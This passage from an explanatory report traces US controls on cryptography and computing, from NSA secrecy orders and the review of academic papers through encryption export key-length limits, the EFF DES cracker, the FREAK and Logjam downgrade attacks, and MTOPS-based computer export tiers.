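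The NSA had firmer powers over inventors who wanted patents. Congress first allowed secrecy orders on private inventions in 1917, for wartime only, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 carried them into peacetime. The House committee described how the process worked:

1. The inventor files an application, and examiners with security clearances compare it with the defence agencies' lists of sensitive subjects.
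2. If the government has no property interest in the invention, the Patent Office shows the application to defence agencies whenever it thinks that disclosure "might" harm national security. If an agency does have a property interest, that agency alone can ask for an order.
3. For a private invention, the Patent Office must issue an order if the agency's head decides that disclosure "would" do such harm.
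4. The order lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. The inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, and then appeal to the secretary of commerce.
5. Once the office finds that the invention deserves a patent, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency, both for damage from the order and for any government use of the invention. An inventor who thinks the award too small can sue.

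In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings, which usually came from agencies and their contractors. The other 43 covered unmarked applications, and these orders were likely to surprise the applicants.

The safeguards in steps 4 and 5 were weaker in practice. President Truman's declaration of a national emergency in December 1950 kept existing orders in force without yearly review until March 1979. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and agencies withdrew all three orders before the secretary ruled. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, while the military's patent board and its predecessor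 had requested more than 41,000 orders since 1940. Defence agencies also refused to pay where the government was the only intended buyer and had not used the invention, since they saw no lost sales. It was hard for an inventor with civilian customers in mind to prove what buyers would pay for something they were not allowed to hear about.

About 3,500 secrecy orders were in force in 1980. The latest count, for fiscal 2025, is 6,543, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law. The total rose by 72 from a year earlier, and 18 of the orders issued in 2025 applied to private inventors. The NSA now requests few new orders on cryptography. Aftergood lists the agency as the sponsor of only two orders in the five years to 2024.

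### The Davida and Nicolai orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978 the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. They risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if they discussed the device with anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

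Davida could not see how to obey the order. He had already described some of the work in a grant proposal, and the department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. The government wanted the names of everyone who had received it from him, which would have made his colleagues subject to the order too. He also worried that he would have to prove he was not the source if the idea leaked.

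At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and two partners planned to sell. Newspapers reported both cases. The Patent Office lifted the order on Davida's invention in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October, and Nicolai's group received its patent in 1980.

Inman told the House subcommittee that the law was sound but that officials had applied it carelessly. He said a middle-level employee had requested the Davida order to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed. NSA staff had disagreed about the scrambler, and Inman had decided quickly. He also said the publicity had helped to market the scrambler.

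The explanation given by Inman, the NSA's director, leaves out a flaw in the law. He conceded that if Davida had published in an academic journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The Act therefore gave the agency power only over inventors who sought legal protection for their ideas.

### The dispute over research grants

The government could use funding to influence research before there was anything to publish. In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether only the NSA could legally pay for work on cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for such a restriction. Two NSA officials visited the NSF in May 1977 to discuss coordination, and an NSF programme officer agreed to send them proposals for comment. The NSF would not accept a recommendation against a project unless the NSA gave reasons.

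Such reviews depend on the reviewer seeing where a vague proposal may lead. The NSA had earlier approved a funding proposal from Rivest, who later used the money to help develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was worded so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat".

In the summer of 1980 Inman, the NSA's director, wrote to the National Science Foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He argued that their likely results would seriously harm national security if published, and suggested that both men contact the NSA about funding. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. After the White House intervened, the NSA and the foundation both continued to fund cryptography.

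The foundation approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 with the new condition that he report any result that might need classification, let the foundation review it, and delay publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected to this wording in Rivest's case, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated a new version, which delayed Rivest's grant for much of a year, until September 1981. The NSA did not stop either project.

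### Inman's case and the voluntary review of papers

Inman became director in the summer of 1977, and Meyer wrote his letter on Inman's first day. Inman was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since its main buyers were governments and, as he later put it, drug dealers, so he went to California to ask them why. Hellman and others explained that businesses were connecting their computers and would need to protect them, and that the government would not supply the means to do so.

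This did not remove the NSA's worries. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not break, or learn from published papers that their existing ones were weak. Papers might also help them attack American codes. Wallerstein explains that this last danger was greater than it looked because code machines stay in service for decades. Some of those in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030. A theoretical advance could shorten the life of all this equipment.

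Weak civilian codes are also a security problem, which undercuts this argument. Hellman made this point in his 1977 memo to Schwartz, and Wallerstein notes that foreign agents could damage an economy by tampering with badly protected data. The NSA could measure what it lost when a foreign embassy changed its cipher, but no agency kept a similar account of what banks and factories lost by using poor ciphers.

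An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary measures. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The proposal was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history, because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over research. He then turned to the universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

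The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances, so they had to take the need for secrecy on trust, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily if review was voluntary. As late as September 1980, the public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion on prior restraint, although it was directly relevant to their task.

In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would not have to take part or accept the committee's advice.

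Davida, a member, voted against it. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA was unhappy because it thought the scheme was too weak. Since the journal received each paper at the same time as the agency, a "blockbuster" could get out before anyone at the NSA had understood it.

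By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. In 1996, National Research Council staff and members found that the agency had asked for only a few changes, and they saw no lasting harm to research. This is good evidence that the scheme did little harm to research, but it doesn't tell us much about whether the scheme protected anything, because authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit their papers.

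The scheme suited a small field. In 1982 a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge them. Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. In 1996 the National Research Council still described it as in effect, so it seems to have faded without anyone abolishing it. By then the government was relying on limits to the export of encryption products.

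Inman later said that his fears had been exaggerated. Few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so the NSA lost less foreign traffic than it had expected. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that, given the choice again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could supply systems to protect companies' secrets. He was thinking of the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet.

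### The Corson report

By 1982 the argument had spread beyond cryptography. In January Inman, now deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, gave a speech on science and national security. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, later recalled that it set off a wide debate. The Defense Department and the NSF paid for a study of the problem, and Corson led the panel.

The panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring much Western technology, some of it damaging to American security. But among the serious cases that officials showed it, the panel found no documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. Equipment sales, spying and illegal trade mattered more. The panel was most concerned about know-how, such as the recipe for making a microchip, which a visitor learns over months in a laboratory and can seldom get from a paper.

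In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel recommended leaving university research free of restrictions unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic discoveries soon lead to applications.
- It has identifiable, direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
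- The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it has equally secure controls.

Together these form a capability threshold expressed in words instead of numbers. The panel tested it on two fields, and both stayed free of restrictions. Research on monoclonal antibodies, proteins that laboratories make to bind to a chosen target, was moving quickly but offered no significant military advantage. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but was a mature science.

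A field that met all four conditions would face classification or, in "gray areas" where classification was inappropriate, mild limits written into the research contract. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on the project. It could also ask to see manuscripts when they went to the publisher and suggest changes within 60 days, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel reasoned that the United States gained more from openness than it lost because it turned discoveries into products faster than its rivals did. The panel cited the transistor, whose free publication in the early 1950s helped American electronics and computer companies take the lead.

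The panel did not run public-key cryptography through its own conditions, but the result is instructive.

| Condition | Just before publication in 1976 | In 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid development, soon applied | Probably met | Met |
| Direct military use, or dual-use and production-related | Met, since armed forces encrypt messages | Met |
| Significant near-term Soviet advantage | Doubtful | Doubtful |
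| No source outside secure control | Apparently met | Not met |

The third condition decides the case. The Soviet Union already had capable codemakers, and the panel thought that Soviet weapons designers were slow to adopt new science. Much of the NSA's concern was about other countries, whose gains the condition does not cover. Inman could still have argued that a Soviet switch to unbreakable ciphers would be a grave loss, and outsiders without access to intelligence could not have refuted him. When a threshold is written in words, whoever applies it must decide what terms such as "significant" and "near-term" mean.

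Whether the fourth condition is met depends on timing. The United States could no longer control the source once 7,000 people had asked for the RSA report. To use these conditions, a government would have had to recognise the importance of Diffie and Hellman's idea before they published it, and the NSA failed to recognise the importance of Rivest's first proposal. Even then, contract limits short of classification would have delayed a paper by only about two months.

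The panel's view of know-how also fits cryptography badly, because a competent programmer could build a working system from a few published pages, with no apprenticeship. The panel did treat cryptography as a special case when it doubted that voluntary review would work in other fields, since they lacked the small community and the expert agency that had made it possible.

### NSDD-189

President Reagan settled the general policy on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The definition excludes industrial development, design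 and production, as well as research that a company keeps to itself.

The directive requires the results to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security demands control, the agency must classify the work. It must consider whether classification is needed before it awards the money, and review its grants periodically afterwards. Reagan went further than Corson's panel by leaving out its gray areas, so an official who is worried about a project must either justify classifying it or leave it unrestricted.

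The directive has one large exception, which lets agencies restrict unclassified research "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Those statutes include the export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon argued that the directive and its accompanying memorandum contained a loophole. The directive is also only a president's instruction to the executive branch, so Congress can override it and a later president can withdraw it.

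NSDD-189 remains the basic policy on publishing research results. The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) applied it to research under military contracts. Newer restrictions mostly concern the people and institutions that American scientists work with. According to the Association of American Universities, Congress has barred Defense Department funding for universities that do fundamental research with foreign institutions on an official list, and extended these limits in the defence act for fiscal 2026. These limits fall within the directive's exception for restrictions set by statute.

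Agencies tightened their rules further in 2026. Quaggin (2026) reported in July, in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, that the NSF had moved from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees. In August the Defense Department ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties and end "problematic" ones or risk losing funds (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *What to Know About the Pentagon’s Crackdown on Universities’ Foreign Research Ties*). By December the NSF had dropped some of its most disputed proposals for grants, but research groups were still pressing it to revise its limits on foreign collaboration (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*).

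## Encryption exports and key-length limits, 1992 to 2000

Voluntary review of academic papers did not cover commercial products, and by the 1990s American companies wanted to include encryption in software they sold worldwide. The government treated most such products as munitions. In 1992 it agreed to ease the export rules for products below a capability threshold, measured by key length in bits.

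### Key length and exhaustive search

A key is a string of ones and zeros. An attacker who finds no weakness in a cipher can still try every possible key until one turns the message into readable text. Cryptographers call this exhaustive search, or brute force. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying about half of them.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so the average search takes 550 billion attempts. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that could test roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the average search takes about 6 seconds for a 40-bit key. A 56-bit key takes an average of 36 quadrillion attempts, or about 4.6 days at the same speed.

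| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 6 seconds |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 26 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 3.2 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 220 million years |

Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work, so ten added bits multiply it by 1,024. Yet Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Companies therefore saved almost nothing by selling the weaker version, and sold it mainly because of export law.

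Key length is a proxy measure, since it sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength. The National Research Council looked at a Danish product that used a 56-bit cipher but made its keys from eight typed characters. If a user typed only lower-case letters, there were 26⁸ possible keys, or about 209 billion, fewer than a 40-bit key offers.

These figures apply to ciphers in which both sides share one secret key. Public-key systems such as RSA need keys at least ten times as long for the same security, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every key. Most products used a public-key system to agree on a secret key and a shared-key cipher to encrypt the message, so export rules needed a limit for each.

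### The 1992 arrangement

Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence. Officials then relaxed the rules in stages, and from 1990 they could move mass-market software to the Commerce Department's more lenient list case by case. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) nevertheless described the controls as an effective ban on American exports. On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. It covered mass-market software that used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security. The State Department would automatically transfer a product to the Commerce list if it met these conditions:

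- The key was 40 bits long.
- The product did not encrypt the same data with both ciphers.
- Neither the user nor another program could change the encryption or the way the product handled keys.
- Any public key that protected the secret key was no longer than 512 bits.

To check a product, the department sent the company test data and a key. The company encrypted the data and sent back the result, which had to match the known answer. The department published these requirements in its newsletter instead of in the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

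The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and suspected that it was a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would allow a product to be exported only if the agency could easily break its encryption. The council objected that, if this were true, companies and the agency could never agree on an acceptable level of encryption.

The arithmetic supports the outsiders' suspicion, however. Blaze and colleagues estimated that in late 1995 a $10 million machine with custom chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.005 seconds. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same money in mid-1992 would have bought about a fifth of that speed, enough to find about 40 keys a second. A single office workstation would have needed years to find one. Officials probably accepted 40 bits because an intelligence agency could break such keys far more easily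 than an ordinary eavesdropper could.

Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quotes one of the early critics, who said a 40-bit system would "promulgate a false sense of security".

Companies that wanted to export stronger encryption generally needed a munitions licence, which the State Department usually issued for one transaction at a time. But products made only for banking could use keys of any length, and officials usually approved strong encryption for American companies' foreign offices. These approvals were slow and hard to predict. The NSA measured the wait from the formal application, which made it a few weeks, while companies also counted the months they had already spent negotiating changes to the product. One firm was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that officials had described as a formality. When a US bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the State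 Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company got the contract.

### Higher limits in exchange for access to keys

The Clinton administration offered to let companies export encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, provided that the government could access the keys. It had introduced the idea in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The chip used a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys, and the government would make a copy of the key available to police with legal authority for a wiretap, an arrangement called key escrow. The National Research Council reports that almost all the written comments on the plan were hostile, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994.

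In August 1995 the administration proposed to apply the same principle to exports. Software with keys of up to 64 bits could move to the Commerce list if the keys were "properly escrowed". An outsider would need almost 17 million times (2²⁴) as long to search for a 64-bit key as for a 40-bit one, but the longer key would give foreign customers no extra protection from an American agency that could obtain it from escrow.

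### How researchers overtook the limit

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of an encrypted session between Netscape's web browser and the company's online shop, and challenged people to decrypt it. The session used 40-bit RC4 and contained an order form with an invented name and address. Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search for the key. He found it in eight days, after trying just over half the possible keys. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists a second group that broke the same session at almost the same time.

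Doligez needed eight days and 120 computers to break one session, which made the method impractical for stealing a credit card number, so the break did not show that online shoppers were in immediate danger. But many people could get access to the kind of equipment he used, and others soon did the same work faster or with fewer machines. In August about 200 volunteers broke another session in 32 hours. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched Doligez's eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later Ian Goldberg, at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

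Blaze and six other cryptographers worked out what each kind of attacker could do in late 1995. They considered three types of hardware: ordinary computers, programmable chips that anyone could buy, and custom chips, which are expensive to design but cheap to make in quantity.

| Attacker's budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Length needed for protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Spare time on ordinary computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
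| $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. Because secrets and equipment last for years, the paper also allowed for 20 years of faster computers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles a little over 13 times in 20 years, and each doubling offsets one bit of key length. The paper therefore added 14 bits and rounded up to a minimum of 90.

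The Business Software Alliance, whose members wanted looser export rules, paid for the one-day meeting behind the report. Clayton also thinks the report's speed estimates for programmable chips were optimistic. He adds that this changes the necessary key length by only a couple of bits, because cutting an attacker's speed to a quarter has the same effect as adding two bits to the key. The case against 40-bit keys would hold even if the estimates were off by much more.

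The National Research Council published a study of cryptography policy later in 1996. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and heard the government's secret evidence. They concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without it. The council recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. It said companies should be able to easily export products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted for unclassified data in 1977. In return, companies would give the government full technical details, including source code if necessary, which the government would promise to keep confidential. They would also have to prevent users from running DES several times to get more protection.

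The committee chose DES because researchers had studied it in public for 20 years without finding a practical shortcut, and because customers everywhere knew the name. Breaking it would take 65,536 times as long as breaking a 40-bit cipher. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only very determined and well-funded organisations could search for its keys.

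This forecast was already hard to reconcile with the estimate by Blaze and colleagues that $300,000 would buy a machine able to find a DES key in three hours. But nobody had publicly built one, so officials could still argue that the threat was theoretical. In June 1997 a network of volunteers, using as many as 14,000 computers in a single day, broke a DES message after about three months. That month Louis Freeh, the FBI director, and William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, cited this kind of effort to Congress as evidence that searching for keys was impractical. When Freeh asked how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message, Crowell answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years."

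### The EFF machine

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, built a machine to refute such claims. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), the machine consisted of an ordinary personal computer connected to about 1,500 custom chips. Each chip contained many search circuits, each of which tested 2.5 million keys a second. The circuits threw out nearly all the wrong keys and passed the few remaining possible keys to the computer, which checked them properly.

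The group budgeted about $210,000, with $80,000 for design, assembly and testing and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the control software. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of whom worked on the project full-time.

On 13 July 1998 the machine began searching for the key to a DES-encrypted message in a contest set by RSA's research laboratory. It found the key in 56 hours, after testing 24.8% of the possibilities at an average of 89 billion keys a second. The run was lucky, since the designers expected an average of 4.5 days and some of the chips had manufacturing faults. But searching every key would still have taken only about nine days, and spending twice as much on the machine would have roughly doubled its speed. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

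Crowell's answer to Freeh may have been correct for a supercomputer. His figure of 7,000 years to break a 64-bit key implies a speed of between 40 and 80 million keys a second, depending on whether he meant the average time or the time to try every key. Each of EFF's 1,500 chips was about that fast. But a supercomputer such as a Cray was the wrong benchmark, because it is built for many kinds of calculation, and anyone serious about breaking DES would have used chips built only to search for keys.

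The machine also let outsiders check the earlier estimates. Per dollar, it tested keys about 25 times more slowly than Blaze and colleagues had predicted for custom chips. That is a large engineering error, but it equals less than five bits of key length, far too little to support the official position.

EFF published the full design, but only in a printed book, because putting it online might have broken the export rules.

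### The relaxations from 1996 to 2002

The Clinton administration raised the limit in steps, at first in return for promises about key recovery, a broader term for systems that let an authorised third party get the key. At the end of 1996 it took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. A rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (1996), then the department's licensing office, let companies export 56-bit DES and its equivalents from 30 December. To qualify, a company had to commit to making or selling products with recoverable keys and to helping build the system that would manage the keys. The bureau reviewed each company's progress every six months.

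In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the government began to drop that bargain. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed companies to export general-purpose products with keys of any length to banks and financial institutions in specified countries, without requiring a recovery feature. It did not cover voice products.

FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes the next step, which let companies export 56-bit products after a single technical review to any user outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies no longer had to submit plans for key recovery. The update also allowed public keys of up to 1,024 bits, and keys of any length for the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. In a rule of 31 December 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) ended the six-monthly reviews and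 eased exports to insurers, medical users and online merchants. These changes came less than six months after a small charity had shown that it could break a 56-bit key in days.

The largest change came on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption products of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users outside embargoed countries. Exporters still had paperwork to do, and FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* described the rules as enormously complicated and noted that they still controlled even widely available products above 64 bits. In June 2002 a Commerce Department rule let companies sell mass-market products above 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review.

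The US control list still contains a 56-bit limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) replaced one mention of it with the phrase "described security algorithm", but that phrase still covers shared-key ciphers above 56 bits and RSA above 512 bits. Modern products commonly use 128 or 256 bits, so nearly all of them exceed the limit. The consequences of exceeding it have changed since 1992, when a company usually needed a munitions licence. Most commercial products now qualify for exemptions, sometimes after a review or with a duty to report.

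### What the controls achieved and cost

Officials wanted export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they did not claim that the controls could prevent it for ever. They also wanted to learn about new products from the companies that applied for licences. Supporters of the controls pointed out that few people abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic American agencies intercepted was unencrypted.

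The National Research Council agreed that the controls had made a real difference. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, and few foreign firms offered everyday software with built-in encryption. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with this feature. People could download strong encryption as a separate program, but most did not, and large companies preferred software from a supplier they knew.

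The controls' share of the delay is hard to determine, because few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them. The committee thought that export limits and indifference had both contributed. The controls also missed some of the most important targets, since major powers designed their own ciphers. They worked best against foreigners who used whatever encryption came with their software, and those users may still have produced a great deal of useful traffic.

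Industry groups relied heavily on evidence that foreign products were already available. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996. By December 1997 it had found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones. This shows that foreign programmers knew how to use the cipher, but a count of products is weak evidence of their quality. The company had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products in its survey. The committee read the brochures and manuals for a sample of foreign products and found serious mistakes, though American products were not necessarily better. One British product, for example, accepted a key of one character.

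Estimates of lost sales varied by a factor of more than 100. The lowest put the affected market at a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only products sold for security. The highest ran to tens of billions, counting any hardware or software that might contain encryption. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses for 1993, and told the committee about one company that had lost a third of its revenue. Such cases are believable, but they can't be added up into a reliable total, because a customer may reject an American product for its price as well as its weak encryption, and a customer who expects licensing trouble may never ask for a bid.

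The better-documented harm was to Americans, who were legally free to use any encryption they liked. Companies disliked making and supporting two versions of a program, so many sold the exportable one everywhere. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption in shops, but the version people could download had to use weak encryption, and far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption as the default. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" encryption sales inside the United States. This helped police who relied on wiretaps, but Congress had never voted to limit what encryption Americans could use.

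The controls probably gave the intelligence agencies several years of easier access to ordinary commercial traffic. They also weakened protection for everyone who used the same software. Only the agencies could measure how much they had gained, and they did not publish it.

### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm from the limits came 15 years after they ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first select which ciphers to use. In the 1990s the designers of this procedure included "export" options, with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys, so that American and foreign software could communicate. After 2000 hardly anyone needed these options, but many programmers and website operators left them in place.

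Clayton records that in 1999 researchers needed more than five months, 292 computers and a Cray to factor a 512-bit number into its two primes, which is enough to break an RSA key of that length. By 2015 anyone could do it in several hours on rented computers for about $100.

In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and other institutions announced an attack they called FREAK, short for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". It worked as follows:

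1. The attacker sits between the browser and the website, for example by controlling a wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit public key, signed with its normal strong key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key, but because of a programming error it accepts one.
4. The attacker, who has already split that key into its two primes, recovers the session's secret and can read or alter everything that follows.

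The attacker could do the slow work in advance because many websites used the same export key for days or weeks. The error affected Apple's Safari, Android's built-in browser and others. University of Michigan researchers scanned the internet and found that 26.3% of all servers offering secure web connections would accept export-grade RSA, as would 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust.

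Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack called Logjam. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret by swapping numbers each calculates from a shared prime. The attacker again asked for the export version, this time with a 512-bit prime. The attack worked even on browsers without a programming error, because the website's signature did not cover the choice of cipher and an export-grade reply looked like a normal one with a small prime.

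Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime. After a week of calculations for one common prime, the team could break each new connection that used it in about a minute. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% accepted the export version, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime.

Website operators are partly to blame, because they could have removed the export options at any time after 2000. But they had little reason to look for them, since a modern browser and server would never choose a weak cipher unless somebody interfered. Browser makers responded to the two attacks by fixing the error behind FREAK and rejecting 512-bit primes.

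## Performance limits on exported computers and chips, 1991 to 2026

Officials kept the 40-bit limit on encryption keys for years, but they had to repeatedly raise the export limits on computers because each new generation of office machines matched the performance of supercomputers from a few years earlier.

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to communist countries through CoCom. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for those countries needed a licence. Personal computers made this unworkable because factories around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department began exempting some models. Supercomputers remained under control. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main producers, agreed to coordinate exports of about ten named machines, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University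 study of the controls (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance limit of 195 MTOPS. Sales of faster machines required safeguards that depended on the destination, such as round-the-clock surveillance or restrictions on who could use the computer.

### How MTOPS rated a computer

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the rating from a machine's hardware specifications, without running a program on it. They adjusted each processor's peak speed for word length, the number of bits the processor handles at once. The adjustment factor was 1/3 plus the word length divided by 96, so a 64-bit processor counted in full and a 32-bit processor counted for two-thirds. If several processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%.

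A single 64-bit processor that performs 400 million operations a second rates 400 MTOPS. Four of them sharing a memory rate 400 + (3 × 300), or 1,300 MTOPS. The same machine with 32-bit processors of equal speed would rate about 867 MTOPS.

The formula let an export officer compare very different machines quickly, and it did not depend on software. But two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness, partly because the rating left out memory size. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA study in which slightly over half of a set of test programs were too big for any workstation at one of the agency's computing centres. The rating also took little account of how fast processors could exchange data, which often decides how well they work together on a single problem.

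### Sorting countries into tiers

The two governments raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in early 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single limit with different ones for four groups of countries.

| Tier | Examples | Licence requirement in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | None |
| 2 | South America, South-East Asia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
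| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for civilian users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Exports essentially banned |

Officials assigned countries to tiers based partly on whether they had weapons programmes of concern, how well they controlled their own exports and how good their relations with the United States were. Exporters selling to Tier 3 countries had to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military. This was hard in China, where many state companies had ties to the armed forces.

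The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for these computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported these figures in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) and cautioned that the new limits might not explain the whole decline.

### The lower and upper bounds

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the Stanford study to help them choose the new limits. Goodman and colleagues began with three conditions for any such control. Some important military tasks must require a very fast computer, some hostile or worrying country must be able to carry out those tasks, and it must be possible to control the computers. From these conditions they derived a range within which a limit makes sense.

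The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that a determined foreign buyer can get despite the controls. It is set by either the best machines already available in the countries of concern or the best Western machines that nobody can realistically track, whichever are faster. A machine is hard to track if it is small and cheap, if its maker has sold thousands through dealers, or if owners can upgrade it themselves. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics computer with two processors cost $128,000, and the 18-processor version cost $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small machine and add processors later without the maker's knowledge. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such models become uncontrollable about two years after they go on sale, as a second-hand market develops.

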